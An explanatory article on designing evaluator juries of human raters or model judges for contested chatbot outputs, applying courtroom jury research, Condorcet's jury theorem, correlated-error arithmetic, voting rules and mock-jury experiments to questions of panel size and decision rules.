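# Designing evaluator juries for contested AI outputs with findings from jury research

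## What an evaluator jury is and when it is needed

An evaluator jury, or panel, is a group of people or AI models that judge the same AI output and whose judgments together produce one result. Chatbot developers use such panels to decide which answers to train a model towards, which to block, and whether a new version is fit for release. The members may be paid raters, specialists, ordinary users or model judges, which are language models that score an answer or choose between two. Much of the evidence on how panels behave comes from research on courtroom juries, which since the 1950s has studied how a jury's size, membership and voting rule affect its verdicts. Few studies have tested whether those findings hold for panels that judge AI output, so most of their implications for developers are inferred from courtroom research.

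### A reply with no answer key

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about Catholic confession without saying why. The chatbot replies that a man confessed to fiddling his employer's accounts for twenty years, and the priest gave him ten Hail Marys and asked if he would consider a job with the diocese. Is the reply acceptable?

Parts of the question have plain answers. The reply is a joke about confession, the user asked for it, and it names no real priest. Priests do assign prayers such as the Hail Mary as penance. An answer key, a list of right answers fixed in advance, could cover all of this but would miss what people argue about. One practising Catholic may find the joke affectionate, like the ones parishioners tell each other. Another may think that a machine should not make fun of a sacrament, whoever asks. A former Catholic may complain that the joke is too gentle on the Church.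 If a developer wrote "acceptable" in the key and marked raters against it, the key would hold one employee's opinion, and a rater's score would measure agreement with that employee.

Raters also disagree for more ordinary reasons, such as mistakes. A rater might skim the conversation, miss the request, and mark the chatbot down for bringing up religion unprompted. That rater would drop the objection when shown the request again. If the panel has enough careful raters, they will outvote the mistaken one anyway.

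Adding raters will not resolve a disagreement caused by unclear instructions. If the form asks whether a joke is "harmful", one rater takes this to mean somebody could get hurt and answers no, while another takes it to mean somebody could feel insulted and answers yes. The two may agree about everything in the joke. New raters will read the question in the same two ways until somebody rewrites it.

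The disagreement that remains after both repairs is over values. Two raters can read the joke carefully, understand the question the same way, and expect the same reactions from the same people, yet still disagree because one ranks a user's freedom to tease an institution above a believer's wish to keep a rite out of comedy and the other does the reverse. An output that divides informed people like this is a contested output. In practice, disagreements have mixed causes, and a rater's "no" looks the same on the form whatever the cause, so a developer has to repair the facts and the wording first and see what disagreement is left.

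A developer needs a panel mostly when people who understand the question still disagree and a single policy has to cover all of them. One competent checker can settle whether a sum is right, and if a reply affects only the user who asked for it, that user's own rating may be enough.

### Finding an answer and representing a population

People set up panels for two different jobs and often do not say which one they mean. A panel may have to find a correct answer that exists but is hard to determine, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour or whether the chatbot has described the rules of confession accurately. Or it may have to represent a population's judgment, for example by estimating what share of a chatbot's users would accept the diocese joke.

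A design that suits one of these jobs can be wrong for the other. On a panel looking for a correct answer, a rater who repeatedly disagrees with the other eleven is probably careless or confused, and dropping them improves the result. But if the panel is supposed to represent the users, that rater may be the only member from some group of users, such as people who go to confession. Dropping them makes the panel worse but raises its agreement statistics, which many teams monitor, so the change can look like an improvement.

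The two kinds of question also require different recruitment, because an expert panel is a poor sample of the public. Discussion helps when there is an error to find, since a member who has noticed it can point it out to the rest, but a panel that has reached agreement through discussion no longer resembles a public that did not hear it. For a question of fact, the developer wants one verdict, whereas for the joke, a vote of eight to four carries information that is lost if the result is reported only as "acceptable". Someone also has to decide whose judgment counts, and a machine-learning method called jury learning requires the developer to state that choice explicitly.

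Courts expect a jury both to represent the community and to find facts reliably. *Brief of Steven G. Calabresi, Shari S. Diamond, Phoebe C. Ellsworth* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026), submitted to the US Supreme Court by twelve jury scholars, lists five jury functions that the Court has treated as essential: representing a fair cross-section of the community, finding facts reliably, deliberating effectively, protecting the minority from undue pressure by the majority, and reaching sound verdicts.

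When a jury's job is to represent a population, size matters because a larger jury is more likely to include members of small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, six people drawn at random have about a 47% chance of including at least one member (1 − 0.9^6), and twelve people have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12). Calabresi and colleagues work this example for race and add that it applies to any attribute, including social and political attitudes. Because the figures follow from arithmetic alone, they hold equally for people who rate chatbot replies, provided those people are drawn at random from the population in question. They do not apply to twelve runs of one language model, which are not a random sample of any population.

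### How a court jury works

For a US criminal trial, officials summon a pool of eligible residents, called the venire, and the judge and lawyers question them. The judge excuses people "for cause" when they show bias or have a stake in the outcome, and each side may strike a limited number of others without giving a reason (a peremptory challenge). Those who remain form the jury. A panel for the confession joke should include some people a judge would excuse, such as practising Catholics, because their stake in the matter is part of what the developer is trying to learn about.

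The jurors hear the evidence together. The judge then tells them what the prosecution has to prove under the law, and that it must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors withdraw to a private room, choose one juror to preside, argue, and vote as often as they like. The decision rule is the number of jurors who must agree, and a conviction for a serious crime now requires all of them. If one or two holdouts still disagree, the judge will often ask the jury to keep trying. If that fails, the jury is hung, the judge declares a mistrial, and the prosecution may start again with new jurors. By analogy, a hung panel is an evaluator jury that ends without the agreement its decision rule requires. Many evaluator juries skip deliberation entirely, so the members vote alone and software counts the votes.

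The judge's instructions have two rough counterparts in AI evaluation. A scoring rubric is a list of criteria for raters, usually with a scale and some examples. It resembles the part of the instructions that breaks a charge into elements jurors can consider one at a time. A behaviour specification is a longer document, published by a developer, that describes how its models should act across all kinds of requests. It is closer to the law behind the charge, because it is general, its writers had not seen the case at hand, and its principles can conflict. A specification can say that a model should help with humour and should avoid demeaning people for their faith, and still leave open whether the diocese joke demeans anybody. The law has similar gaps. For example, jurors get no number for "reasonable doubt" and have to supply their own sense of it.

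Unlike a judge, who cannot rewrite the offence because the jury has split, a developer can rewrite the rubric after every batch of ratings, and should do so where raters misread it. But a new rule can also make raters agree on a verdict without changing their views. If the rubric says that any joke about a sacrament fails, raters will agree that such a joke fails, but their values will differ as much as before, and the rule's author alone will have settled the matter.

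### The cases that prompted the research

English juries had settled at twelve members by the fourteenth century, and later jurists defended the number by pointing to the twelve apostles and the twelve tribes of Israel. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Supreme Court called the number a "historical accident" and upheld a robbery conviction by six jurors. Smith and Saks (2008), in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, reject that account and argue that after 700 years of common law the framers of the Constitution meant twelve when they wrote "jury". *Williams* matters to researchers mainly because it replaced tradition with a test. As the Court later restated it, a jury need only be large enough to promote deliberation, insulate its members from outside intimidation and provide a representative cross-section of the community. Whether six people do this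 as well as twelve is an empirical question, and the justices answered it with hardly any data. Researchers have since collected data and found that jury size affects deliberation and verdicts.

In *Apodaca v. Oregon* and *Johnson v. Louisiana* (1972), the Supreme Court let the two states keep non-unanimous verdicts. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), it ruled that five jurors were too few. The justices all agreed on that result but not on the reasons, as Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues noted in an earlier brief of the same title. Justice Blackmun relied on studies that compared six jurors with twelve, which is an odd basis for rejecting five. Justice Powell wrote only that "a line has to be drawn somewhere". The Court reversed itself on unanimity in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), and a guilty verdict for a serious crime now requires a unanimous jury. Evangelisto Ramos had received a life sentence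 although two jurors voted to acquit, according to *Supreme Court Holds Jury Verdicts Must Be Unanimous in Criminal Cases* by the Equal Justice Initiative (EJI).

Defendants have since asked the Court to reverse itself on size too. On February 23, 2026, it declined to hear Mark Minor's 2025 petition, which asked for a jury of twelve, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Minor v. Florida*. Less than four months later, it took up the same question in the case of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom six jurors had convicted of practising with a suspended licence. The justices will hear argument on January 13, 2027, according to the Court's calendar *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027*.

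Kian could win a return to twelve-person juries without showing that twelve people judge better than six. Kian's lawyers argue from what the word "jury" meant in 1791 and object to adapting it to "latter-day social science views" (quoted in Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors in Florida case*). Calabresi and colleagues argue from the research, and their brief is more useful to anyone designing a panel. A developer has no founding text to interpret but must still decide how large a panel needs to be and how many of its members have to agree, which is the practical side of the questions the Court took up in 1970 and 1972.

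### Where trials and AI evaluation differ

A criminal jury decides one grave case and disbands, but a developer may have ten thousand replies to judge before a release, most of them of small consequence. If twelve people spent two minutes on each, the work would take 4,000 hours. Cost therefore pushes developers towards smaller juries, models in place of people, or a cheap first check that saves the full panel for replies on which opinion divides. The volume also lets developers test consistency by sending the same reply to two separate panels, whereas no court retries a defendant for that purpose.

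The law presumes a defendant innocent, so doubt favours acquittal, and requiring unanimity makes sense as a way to make conviction hard. The confession joke has no such presumption. Suppose nine members of a panel accept it and three do not. If the developer requires unanimity to release a reply, the joke is blocked, but if the developer requires unanimity to block one, it is released. Caution does not settle the choice, because a refusal also has a downside for the user who wanted the joke and for others who make similar requests. The developer has to choose a default for panels that cannot agree and be ready to defend it. Courtroom evidence in favour of unanimity does not show which default to choose, because it comes from trials, where the law has already set one.

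A trial usually has to settle a question of fact, such as whether the defendant robbed the shop. Researchers can therefore ask how often juries get the answer right, even if they seldom know it themselves. A contested AI output has no such fact to settle, so findings about jury accuracy are relevant to panels that check facts but hardly to a panel that judges a joke. Findings about who speaks, who gives way and which groups are missing from the jury are more likely to apply there.

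Evaluators also work from much less evidence than jurors do. Jurors sit through days of testimony that none of them remembers in full, and a larger jury helps partly because its members fill in each other's gaps. Calabresi and colleagues cite studies in which twelve-person juries recalled the evidence more accurately than six-person ones. That advantage should be small when the whole record is a request and a two-sentence joke that every member can reread, though this is an inference from courtroom juries, not a measurement of evaluators. An evaluator jury tends to lack context. A court would call witnesses to find out who asked for the joke and for what occasion. In an evaluator jury, the developer decides how much of this the members see, and a panel that knows the user is a priest writing a speech for a colleague's retirement may well vote differently from one that has only the text.

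## What the mathematics says about size, shared errors and voting rules

Much of what a panel can and cannot do follows from arithmetic, given a few assumptions about its members. The results apply to any panel that meets these assumptions, whether its members are jurors, paid raters or language models. Several of the assumptions usually fail when the output is contested.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

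In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet asked how often a majority reaches the right answer. In his theorem, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right gives no information about whether another was. If p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be.

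For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances of every result in which more than half are right:

P(n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), with j running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the n voters are right. If three voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7^3 = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7^2 × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With nine such voters, the majority is right in 90.1% of cases.

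If each voter is right less than half the time, each added pair of voters makes the panel worse. When each is right 40% of the time, three voters produce a correct majority in 35.2% of cases and nine in only 26.7%. Sensible people can be wrong more often than right on misleading questions. For example, raters who have never been to confession might be asked to predict whether practising Catholics would accept the joke about the diocese, and might mostly guess wrong in the same direction. A larger panel of such raters would be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

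Adding members is also a slow way to make up for weak ones. Nine voters who are each right 55% of the time reach 62.1%, which is worse than one voter at 70%, and it takes 101 of them to reach about 84%. If an expert who is right 90% of the time has an equal vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right in 79.2% of cases, so the developer would do better to ask the expert alone.

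The usual fix is to give better voters more weight. For independent voters choosing between two equally likely options, the best weight is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. The expert gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so the expert decides every case. A voter who is right exactly half the time gets zero weight, and one who does worse gets a negative weight, because the opposite of that person's vote is informative. A developer can estimate these weights for factual checks by testing raters on items with known answers. No such items exist for the confession joke, and weighting raters by how often they match their colleagues would only reduce the influence of those who disagree.

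### What "right" can mean for a contested output

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before the panel votes and does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this the controversial philosophical premise of the whole literature. The premise does not require morality to be objective. Someone who thinks that societies construct their own moral standards can still use the theorem, provided the standard was in place before the panel met.

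For the confession joke, the correct answer could be a fact about a population, such as whether most of the chatbot's users would accept the reply, which a rater can get right or wrong. It could also be what a competent reader would conclude from the developer's behaviour specification, although a specification with conflicting principles may not imply an answer. If the developer instead defines "acceptable" as whatever the panel decides, the panel cannot be wrong, and the theorem is no reason to prefer nine members to one.

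The question on the rating form has to match the choice. "Is this reply acceptable?" can mean "do you accept it?" or "would most users accept it?", and a practising Catholic who laughed at the joke might answer yes to the first and no to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same ambiguity in presidential elections, where voters may be judging who would best serve the public or who would best satisfy people's preferences. It says the problem in politics is often a badly defined question rather than the lack of a correct answer. The same point applies to rating forms, though only by analogy.

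Members can also report their own views, and the majority vote then serves as the prediction. The verdict is right if it matches what most of the population thinks. Suppose 60% of users would accept the joke. A user picked at random sides with the majority with probability 0.6, so the formula above applies with p = 0.6. Nine random users produce the population's majority view 73.3% of the time, and 101 of them about 98%. Members only need to know their own views, but the developer has to recruit them at random.

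A head count of this kind ignores how much people care. If 60 people out of 100 would each get one unit of enjoyment from the joke and the other 40 would each suffer three units of hurt, the majority accepts a reply that does twice as much harm as good. A developer who wants to account for this has to ask how strongly people feel and then decide how to compare one person's answer with another's, a decision that voting theory cannot settle.

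### Separate votes can share mistakes

Many evaluator juries vote without talking, which stops members from copying one another, but their votes may still not be independent because they can have causes in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. In AI evaluation, a misleading example in the rubric will push every rater the same way, and so will a missing fact, such as that the user was a priest writing a retirement speech. Language models may also have learned from much the same text. When one member errs for one of these reasons, the others are more likely to err too.

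Theorists have tried to save Condorcet's jury theorem by grouping cases that share the same evidence, wording and background influences. Within each group, any remaining mistakes are each voter's own, so the votes are independent. But the theorem then requires voters to be right more than half the time in every group, which is hardly believable for groups in which the evidence misleads everybody. Defining the groups more broadly makes this level of competence plausible, but it also makes independence implausible.

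Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the assumption of constant competence with a weaker one, roughly that favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. They proved that larger groups still do better than smaller ones under this assumption but remain fallible at any size. As groups grow, their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, with neutral cases counting half.

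An invented example shows the size of the effect. Five in six outputs are straightforward, and each rater judges them correctly 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and each rater judges it correctly only 20% of the time. Overall, a rater is still right 70% of the time, as in the first example, but a majority of three raters is now right 76.4% of the time instead of 78.4%, and a majority of nine 82.0% instead of 90.1%. No panel of any size can pass 83.3%, because adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely on the misleading outputs. Better instructions or more context for those outputs would raise that limit.

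Whether members should talk to each other is harder to settle with mathematics. Discussion gives their judgments more causes in common, since each member hears what the others know, but it may also make each member more accurate. Only experiments can show which effect is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually improves judgment, but concedes that groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

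### The effective number of votes

In the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*, the statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula that can be used to calculate how many votes are effectively lost to shared error. Survey researchers need it because people who live on the same street tend to resemble one another, so a hundred interviews on one street provide less information than a hundred across the country.

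To derive it for a panel, let k judges each make errors with the same variance v, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors give no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the two always err on the same items. The variance of the panel's average error has k terms for the judges themselves and k(k − 1) terms for the ordered pairs:

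variance of the average = (k × v + k(k − 1) × r × v) / k^2 = v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

An average of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The panel has as many effective votes as members when r is 0, and only one effective vote, whatever its size, when r is 1. For values in between, the number of effective votes rises towards a limit of 1/r as the panel grows, because the (k − 1)r in the denominator eventually grows in proportion to the k in the numerator.

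| Average correlation of errors | 3 members | 9 members | 12 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between judges' errors, which looks negligible in most settings, reduces a panel of twelve to the equivalent of about six independent votes. At 0.4, going from three judges to twelve quadruples the cost and adds about half a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine model judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes.

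The formula uses only the average correlation, which can hide a panel's structure. Suppose seven of nine model judges are copies of one model and the other two are independent of it and of each other. The average correlation is 0.58, and the formula gives 1.6 effective votes. The panel contains three independent opinions, but a simple majority always follows the seven copies. To find the copies, the developer has to look at the correlation between each pair of judges, and should then count the copies as one vote.

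The effective number of votes measures how noisy the average vote is, but the majority's accuracy also depends on how the errors cluster. In the example with misleading outputs, the errors of any two raters have a correlation of about 0.24, so nine raters are equivalent to 3.1 independent votes. Three independent raters would produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time, but the nine raters do so 82.0% of the time. The effective number is therefore useful for deciding whether another judge is worth paying for, but not for predicting the jury's success rate.

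For a contested output, r also needs a reference point, because nobody can count errors without defining the right answer. If the reference is a population's view, correlated votes mean that the jurors resemble one another more than people drawn at random from that population would. Twelve raters from one parish or office would have this problem even if they all judged carefully and honestly.

### Why unanimity is not neutral

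Requiring unanimity to convict is cautious in a criminal trial because the law treats wrongful conviction as worse than wrongful acquittal. On a panel that screens outputs, a unanimity rule reduces one type of error but increases the other.

If three independent judges each flag 80% of bad outputs and mistakenly flag 20% of good ones, a panel that blocks an output only when all three flag it will catch 0.8^3 = 51.2% of the bad outputs and block 0.2^3 = 0.8% of the good ones. The rates for the other two voting rules can be calculated in the same way. These calculations assume that some outputs really are bad, so they suit factual checks better than judgments of humor.

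| Flags needed to block an output | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| At least two | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 99.2% | 48.8% |

The judges are equally skilled in every row. Which rule is best depends on how many outputs are bad and how serious each kind of error is. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, unanimity misses 49 bad ones and blocks 7 good ones, a majority misses 10 and blocks 94, and the any-one rule misses 1 and blocks 439. If a developer considers missing a bad output as serious as blocking a good one, unanimity is best. A majority becomes the better rule once a miss is more than 2.25 times as serious, and the any-one rule only once it is more than 36 times as serious. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of that ratio to choose a rule.

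The effect of the voting rule also depends on the jury's size. When judges vote separately, each added member makes unanimity harder to reach, and twelve judges like these would all flag a bad output only 6.9% of the time. Courtroom juries avoid this mainly by deliberating before the final vote, and experiments with mock juries have traced how their initial splits turn into verdicts. The US Supreme Court has treated size and voting rule as connected. It had separately allowed six-person juries and split verdicts, but in *Burch v. Louisiana* (1979), which Smith and Saks discuss, it ruled that a jury of six must be unanimous to convict in a serious case.

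Shared errors reduce the differences between voting rules. If the three judges always made the same mistakes, every row of the table would show 80% and 20%. Shared errors can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a vote with one dissent. Suppose twelve judges have the same 80% and 20% rates and err independently, except that in 1% of cases a common fault, such as a broken rubric, makes all twelve flag the output whatever it contains. A twelve-to-nothing vote to flag is then about eight times as likely for a bad output as for a good one. An eleven-to-one vote is about a million times as likely, because the dissent shows that the common fault did not occur. *When Consensus Acquits*, an undated paper on courts whose judges may have been captured, uses a similar argument to explain why a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court. The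 numbers in this example are invented and don't justify copying that rule.

If a fault affected every judge but one, the lone dissent would be worthless as a signal. The example still shows that a developer should check suspiciously perfect agreement before trusting it.

If the jury uses a rubric, the developer must also decide whether to count votes on each criterion or on the final verdict. Suppose a joke must mock the institution and not its believers, and must also suit a user the chatbot knows nothing about. Ana thinks it meets both criteria, Ben only the first, and Chloe only the second. Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so a count by criterion accepts the joke. But only Ana would accept it overall, so a count of final verdicts rejects it by two to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure finds the truth more often depends roughly on whether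 the members judge the parts or the whole more reliably. Even if there is no truth to find, the developer has to pick a procedure before seeing the votes, because picking it afterwards would let the developer choose the verdict.

### When members vote against their own judgment

The calculations so far assume that members vote as they see the case. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that under a unanimity rule, even a juror who wants only a correct verdict may have reason to vote against their own view of the case.

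Suppose a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict and otherwise acquits. Each juror has a private impression of the evidence that is right 70% of the time, and one juror's impression points to innocence. That juror's vote changes the outcome only if the other eleven vote guilty, since otherwise the defendant is acquitted anyway. The juror may therefore reason as if the other eleven had voted guilty. If those eleven vote according to their own impressions, eleven impressions of guilt far outweigh one of innocence, so the juror should vote guilty too.

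If every juror reasoned like this, guilty votes would carry no information and the reasoning would collapse. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no juror can do better by changing strategy alone. In it, a juror with an impression of innocence votes guilty with some probability s. An innocent defendant then receives each guilty vote with probability a = 0.3 + 0.7s, and a guilty defendant with probability g = 0.7 + 0.3s. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and the jurors consider the two possible errors equally bad, s settles where the juror is indifferent:

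0.3 × g^(n − 1) = 0.7 × a^(n − 1)

For twelve jurors, s is about 0.82, and the chance that all twelve vote to convict an innocent defendant is a^12, or 20.7%. If they voted honestly, the chance would be 0.3^12, about one in two million. When seven votes are enough to convict, honest voting is an equilibrium in this example, and the jury convicts 3.9% of innocent defendants. The jury also acquits more guilty defendants under unanimity, 47.8% compared with 11.8% under the seven-vote rule.

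These numbers depend heavily on how certain jurors must be before they convict. If they require at least 90% certainty, jurors in the same model convict about 0.5% of innocent defendants under unanimity and acquit about 86% of guilty ones. More generally, as the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person stays above a fixed level under unanimity but shrinks towards zero under other rules.

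The model leaves out two features of real trials, which *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997, a working paper published in a journal in 2000) adds separately. The first is that a split jury usually hangs instead of acquitting. A juror's vote can therefore change the outcome both when the other eleven vote guilty and when they vote for innocence, and a juror who has to consider both situations has less reason to discount a private impression. The second is that jurors can compare impressions before voting, so they don't need to infer what the others know from an imagined vote. Coughlan found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium with either feature added, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer trial errors than any other rule.

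The second reply is weaker for contested outputs, because members share information freely when they expect to agree about what to do with it. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, note that Coughlan also proved an impossibility result for the classical model, in which members who might still disagree after pooling everything they know cannot all be relied on to pool it honestly. Their own model changes the structure of the information, and honest pooling can then survive such conflict under many conditions. This dispute bears directly on a panel judging the confession joke, since its members may well disagree after hearing everything. Feddersen doubted that discussion would solve unanimity's problems, and told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the rule did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

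Laboratory tests support parts of both positions. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used a jar of coloured balls in place of a defendant. Each participant privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 70% of the time, and the group earned more if it voted for the correct colour. Under unanimity without discussion, participants voted against the ball they had seen about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theoretical predictions were 31% and 65%.

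The group results contradicted the theory, which predicted that wrongful "convictions" would rise from about 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six. Instead, they fell from about 19% to 3%. Unanimity also produced fewer of them than majority rule did. People did vote strategically, but less than the theory predicted. This partly explains the result, because a unanimous conviction in a group of six needs six guilty votes, so even a moderate drop in each person's strategic voting makes wrongful convictions much rarer.

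Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested discussion more fully in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). They varied the decision rule from simple majority to unanimity, and gave some groups common interests and others conflicting ones. The rules led to different outcomes when participants could not talk, broadly as theory predicts, but the differences shrank sharply and decisions improved when they could. Most participants told the others what they had seen. This is good evidence that discussion can make the formal rule matter less. However, the experimenters created the conflicts with payments, and every jar had a true colour, so participants could share evidence of the right answer, which two people who disagree about mocking a sacrament cannot do.

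Raters on many evaluator juries would struggle with this kind of strategic voting. A rater who does not know the decision rule, or how many others are voting, cannot work out when one vote would be decisive. Even informed voters may care more about answering honestly than about a small chance of changing the result, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against the whole theory of strategic voting. In paid rating work, a bonus for agreeing with the other raters is more likely to produce dishonest votes, because it gives a person who objects to the joke a reason to guess the majority answer and give it.

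### Representation as sampling

If the panel's job is to represent a population, its members are a sample of that population, and the mathematics is the same as for an opinion poll. A group that makes up 10% of the population has at least one member on 72% of random panels of twelve and 47% of panels of six. It has at least two on 34% of panels of twelve but only 11% of panels of six. A developer who doesn't want anyone to be the only member of that group on a panel therefore can't rely on random selection at either size. A random panel needs 22 people for a 90% chance of including at least one member of the group, and 38 for a 90% chance of including at least two.

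Small panels are also unreliable guides to the majority view. Suppose again that 60% of users would accept the joke. A random panel of twelve accepts it by majority 66.5% of the time, splits six to six 17.7% of the time, and rejects it 15.8% of the time. Two independently drawn panels would reach the same result only about half the time. Random selection alone can explain such a difference, though a developer might blame careless raters or a vague rubric.

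Requiring eight of the twelve votes to accept or reject makes wrong rejections rare, but leaves about half the panels without a verdict. Under this stricter rule, the panel accepts the joke 43.8% of the time, rejects it 5.7% and hangs 50.5%. A hung panel may fairly reflect a divided public, but the developer needs to decide beforehand what happens to the output in the meantime.

Reporting the split instead of a verdict keeps more information, but twelve votes give only a rough estimate of the true split. When the true share is 60%, the usual margin of error for a random twelve is about 28 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 93 people, and 5 points takes about 370. Few developers will pay for panels that large on every reply, but they could pay for them on a handful of replies that represent a common type of request, and use small panels elsewhere to find out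 which types divide people.

Reserving seats for a minority ensures its presence with fewer jurors than enlarging the jury does. A developer can recruit two members of the 10% group and ten other people, which guarantees the group two voices in any discussion. But the group then holds a sixth of the votes. To estimate the whole population's view, the developer has to count each of those two votes as 0.6 and each of the other ten as 1.08, which restores the group's share to a tenth. Two people are still a tiny sample of the group, and weighting their votes does not make them typical of it.

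## Mock-jury experiments on size and decision rule

Arithmetic can predict how separate votes will add up, but not how people will change their minds during deliberation. Most of the evidence on how they do comes from mock juries, whose members see or read a case, deliberate, and reach a verdict with no legal effect. Researchers use mock juries because real jury rooms are nearly always closed. After recordings of several federal juries caused a public outcry in 1955, the federal government and most states banned access, according to Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) in *Jury Decision Making*. There have been rare exceptions, such as a later recording project in Arizona. Because access was so limited, policymakers based important decisions about jury trials on "untested intuitions" about how juries reach verdicts, as MacCoun (1989) put it in *Experimental Research on Jury Decision-Making*.

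### One case, many juries

A court tries each case once, before one jury. If a jury of six convicts one accused burglar and a jury of twelve acquits another, the reason may be the size of the jury or stronger evidence in the first case. An experimenter can show the same videotaped trial to dozens of juries and vary only their size or decision rule, and can also record the discussions and ask each juror for a private verdict before and after.

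Mock juries are less realistic than real ones because their verdicts don't affect a real defendant. Devine and colleagues found 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999, of which 136 used mock juries, mostly made up of students or local people eligible for jury service. Most experimenters before 1985 had participants read about the case, and a typical study allowed 30 minutes for deliberation.

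These weaknesses matter less for a developer than for a court. A rater who judges the joke about confession and the diocese is more like a mock juror than a real one, because the rater reads a short text, spends a few minutes on it and does not decide whether anyone goes to prison. But mock jurors usually have to decide what happened and apply a legal definition to it, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about people who disagree over values.

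Small samples are a more serious problem, because a jury of twelve produces only one verdict. Kessler (1973, *An Empirical Study of Six and Twelve-Member Jury Decision-Making Processes*) showed a videotaped trial about a car accident to 144 students but got only sixteen results, eight from juries of six and eight from juries of twelve. A verdict required five-sixths of the jurors to agree. Six of the smaller juries and seven of the larger ones found for the defendant, and the other three hung. None found for the plaintiff, although the real dispute had been settled in the plaintiff's favour.

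This result is weak evidence about whether size affects verdicts. Nearly every jury leaned the same way, so a difference could hardly have appeared. There were also too few juries to detect any but a very large effect. Even if four juries of one size had hung and none of the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. A developer who compares two panel designs on a few replies that are easy to judge will have both problems.

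### Juries of six and twelve

Meta-analysis can help with small samples by statistically combining the results of many studies. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of six with juries of twelve. Nine of the studies used real juries and eight used mock ones, for a total of 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Smith and Saks give the results for each outcome.

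| Outcome | Juries of twelve compared with juries of six | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Minority membership | More likely to include at least one member of a minority group; no study found the opposite | below 0.0001 |
| Deliberation time | Longer in all but one study; 44 minutes longer on average in real juries | below 0.05 |
| Recall of evidence | More accurate, both during deliberation and afterwards, but only two studies measured it | below 0.0001 |
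| Hung juries | More frequent in 11 of 15 studies | below 0.0018 |
| Consistency of verdicts | Somewhat higher, but not significantly | 0.261 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if size had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value does not measure how large or important the difference is.

The result on minority membership matches what the sampling odds predict, and studies of real trials agree with it. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), which analysed 277 civil trials, found that jury size had a substantial effect on minority representation. Lawyers' challenges had no overall effect, because the two sides' challenges cancelled each other out. The National Center for State Courts cites a study of 133 trials in California in which juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries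 of twelve to have at most one Black member. A developer who recruits evaluators at random can expect the same effect, since it depends only on sampling.

If larger panels deliberate longer, their cost grows faster than their headcount, because every member sits through the extra time. If six people take an hour and twelve take 44 minutes longer, paid time rises from 6 hours to almost 21. The 44 minutes come from real trials, and a panel discussing a two-sentence joke would presumably need much less. The extra time may mean that jurors are catching more errors, or only that more people are waiting to speak.

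An experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens (2002), published too late for the meta-analysis, helps to distinguish these explanations. They showed a videotaped civil trial to 567 people eligible for jury service, in juries of six and twelve. The larger juries deliberated longer and recalled more probative information, which bears on what a party has to prove. They also relied less on irrelevant evidence and on statements that only expressed an opinion, according to Smith and Saks. At least some of the extra time therefore went into using the evidence better. Evaluators would benefit most from this when the record is long, such as several hundred actions by a software agent, though no experiment described here has measured the effect in evaluators.

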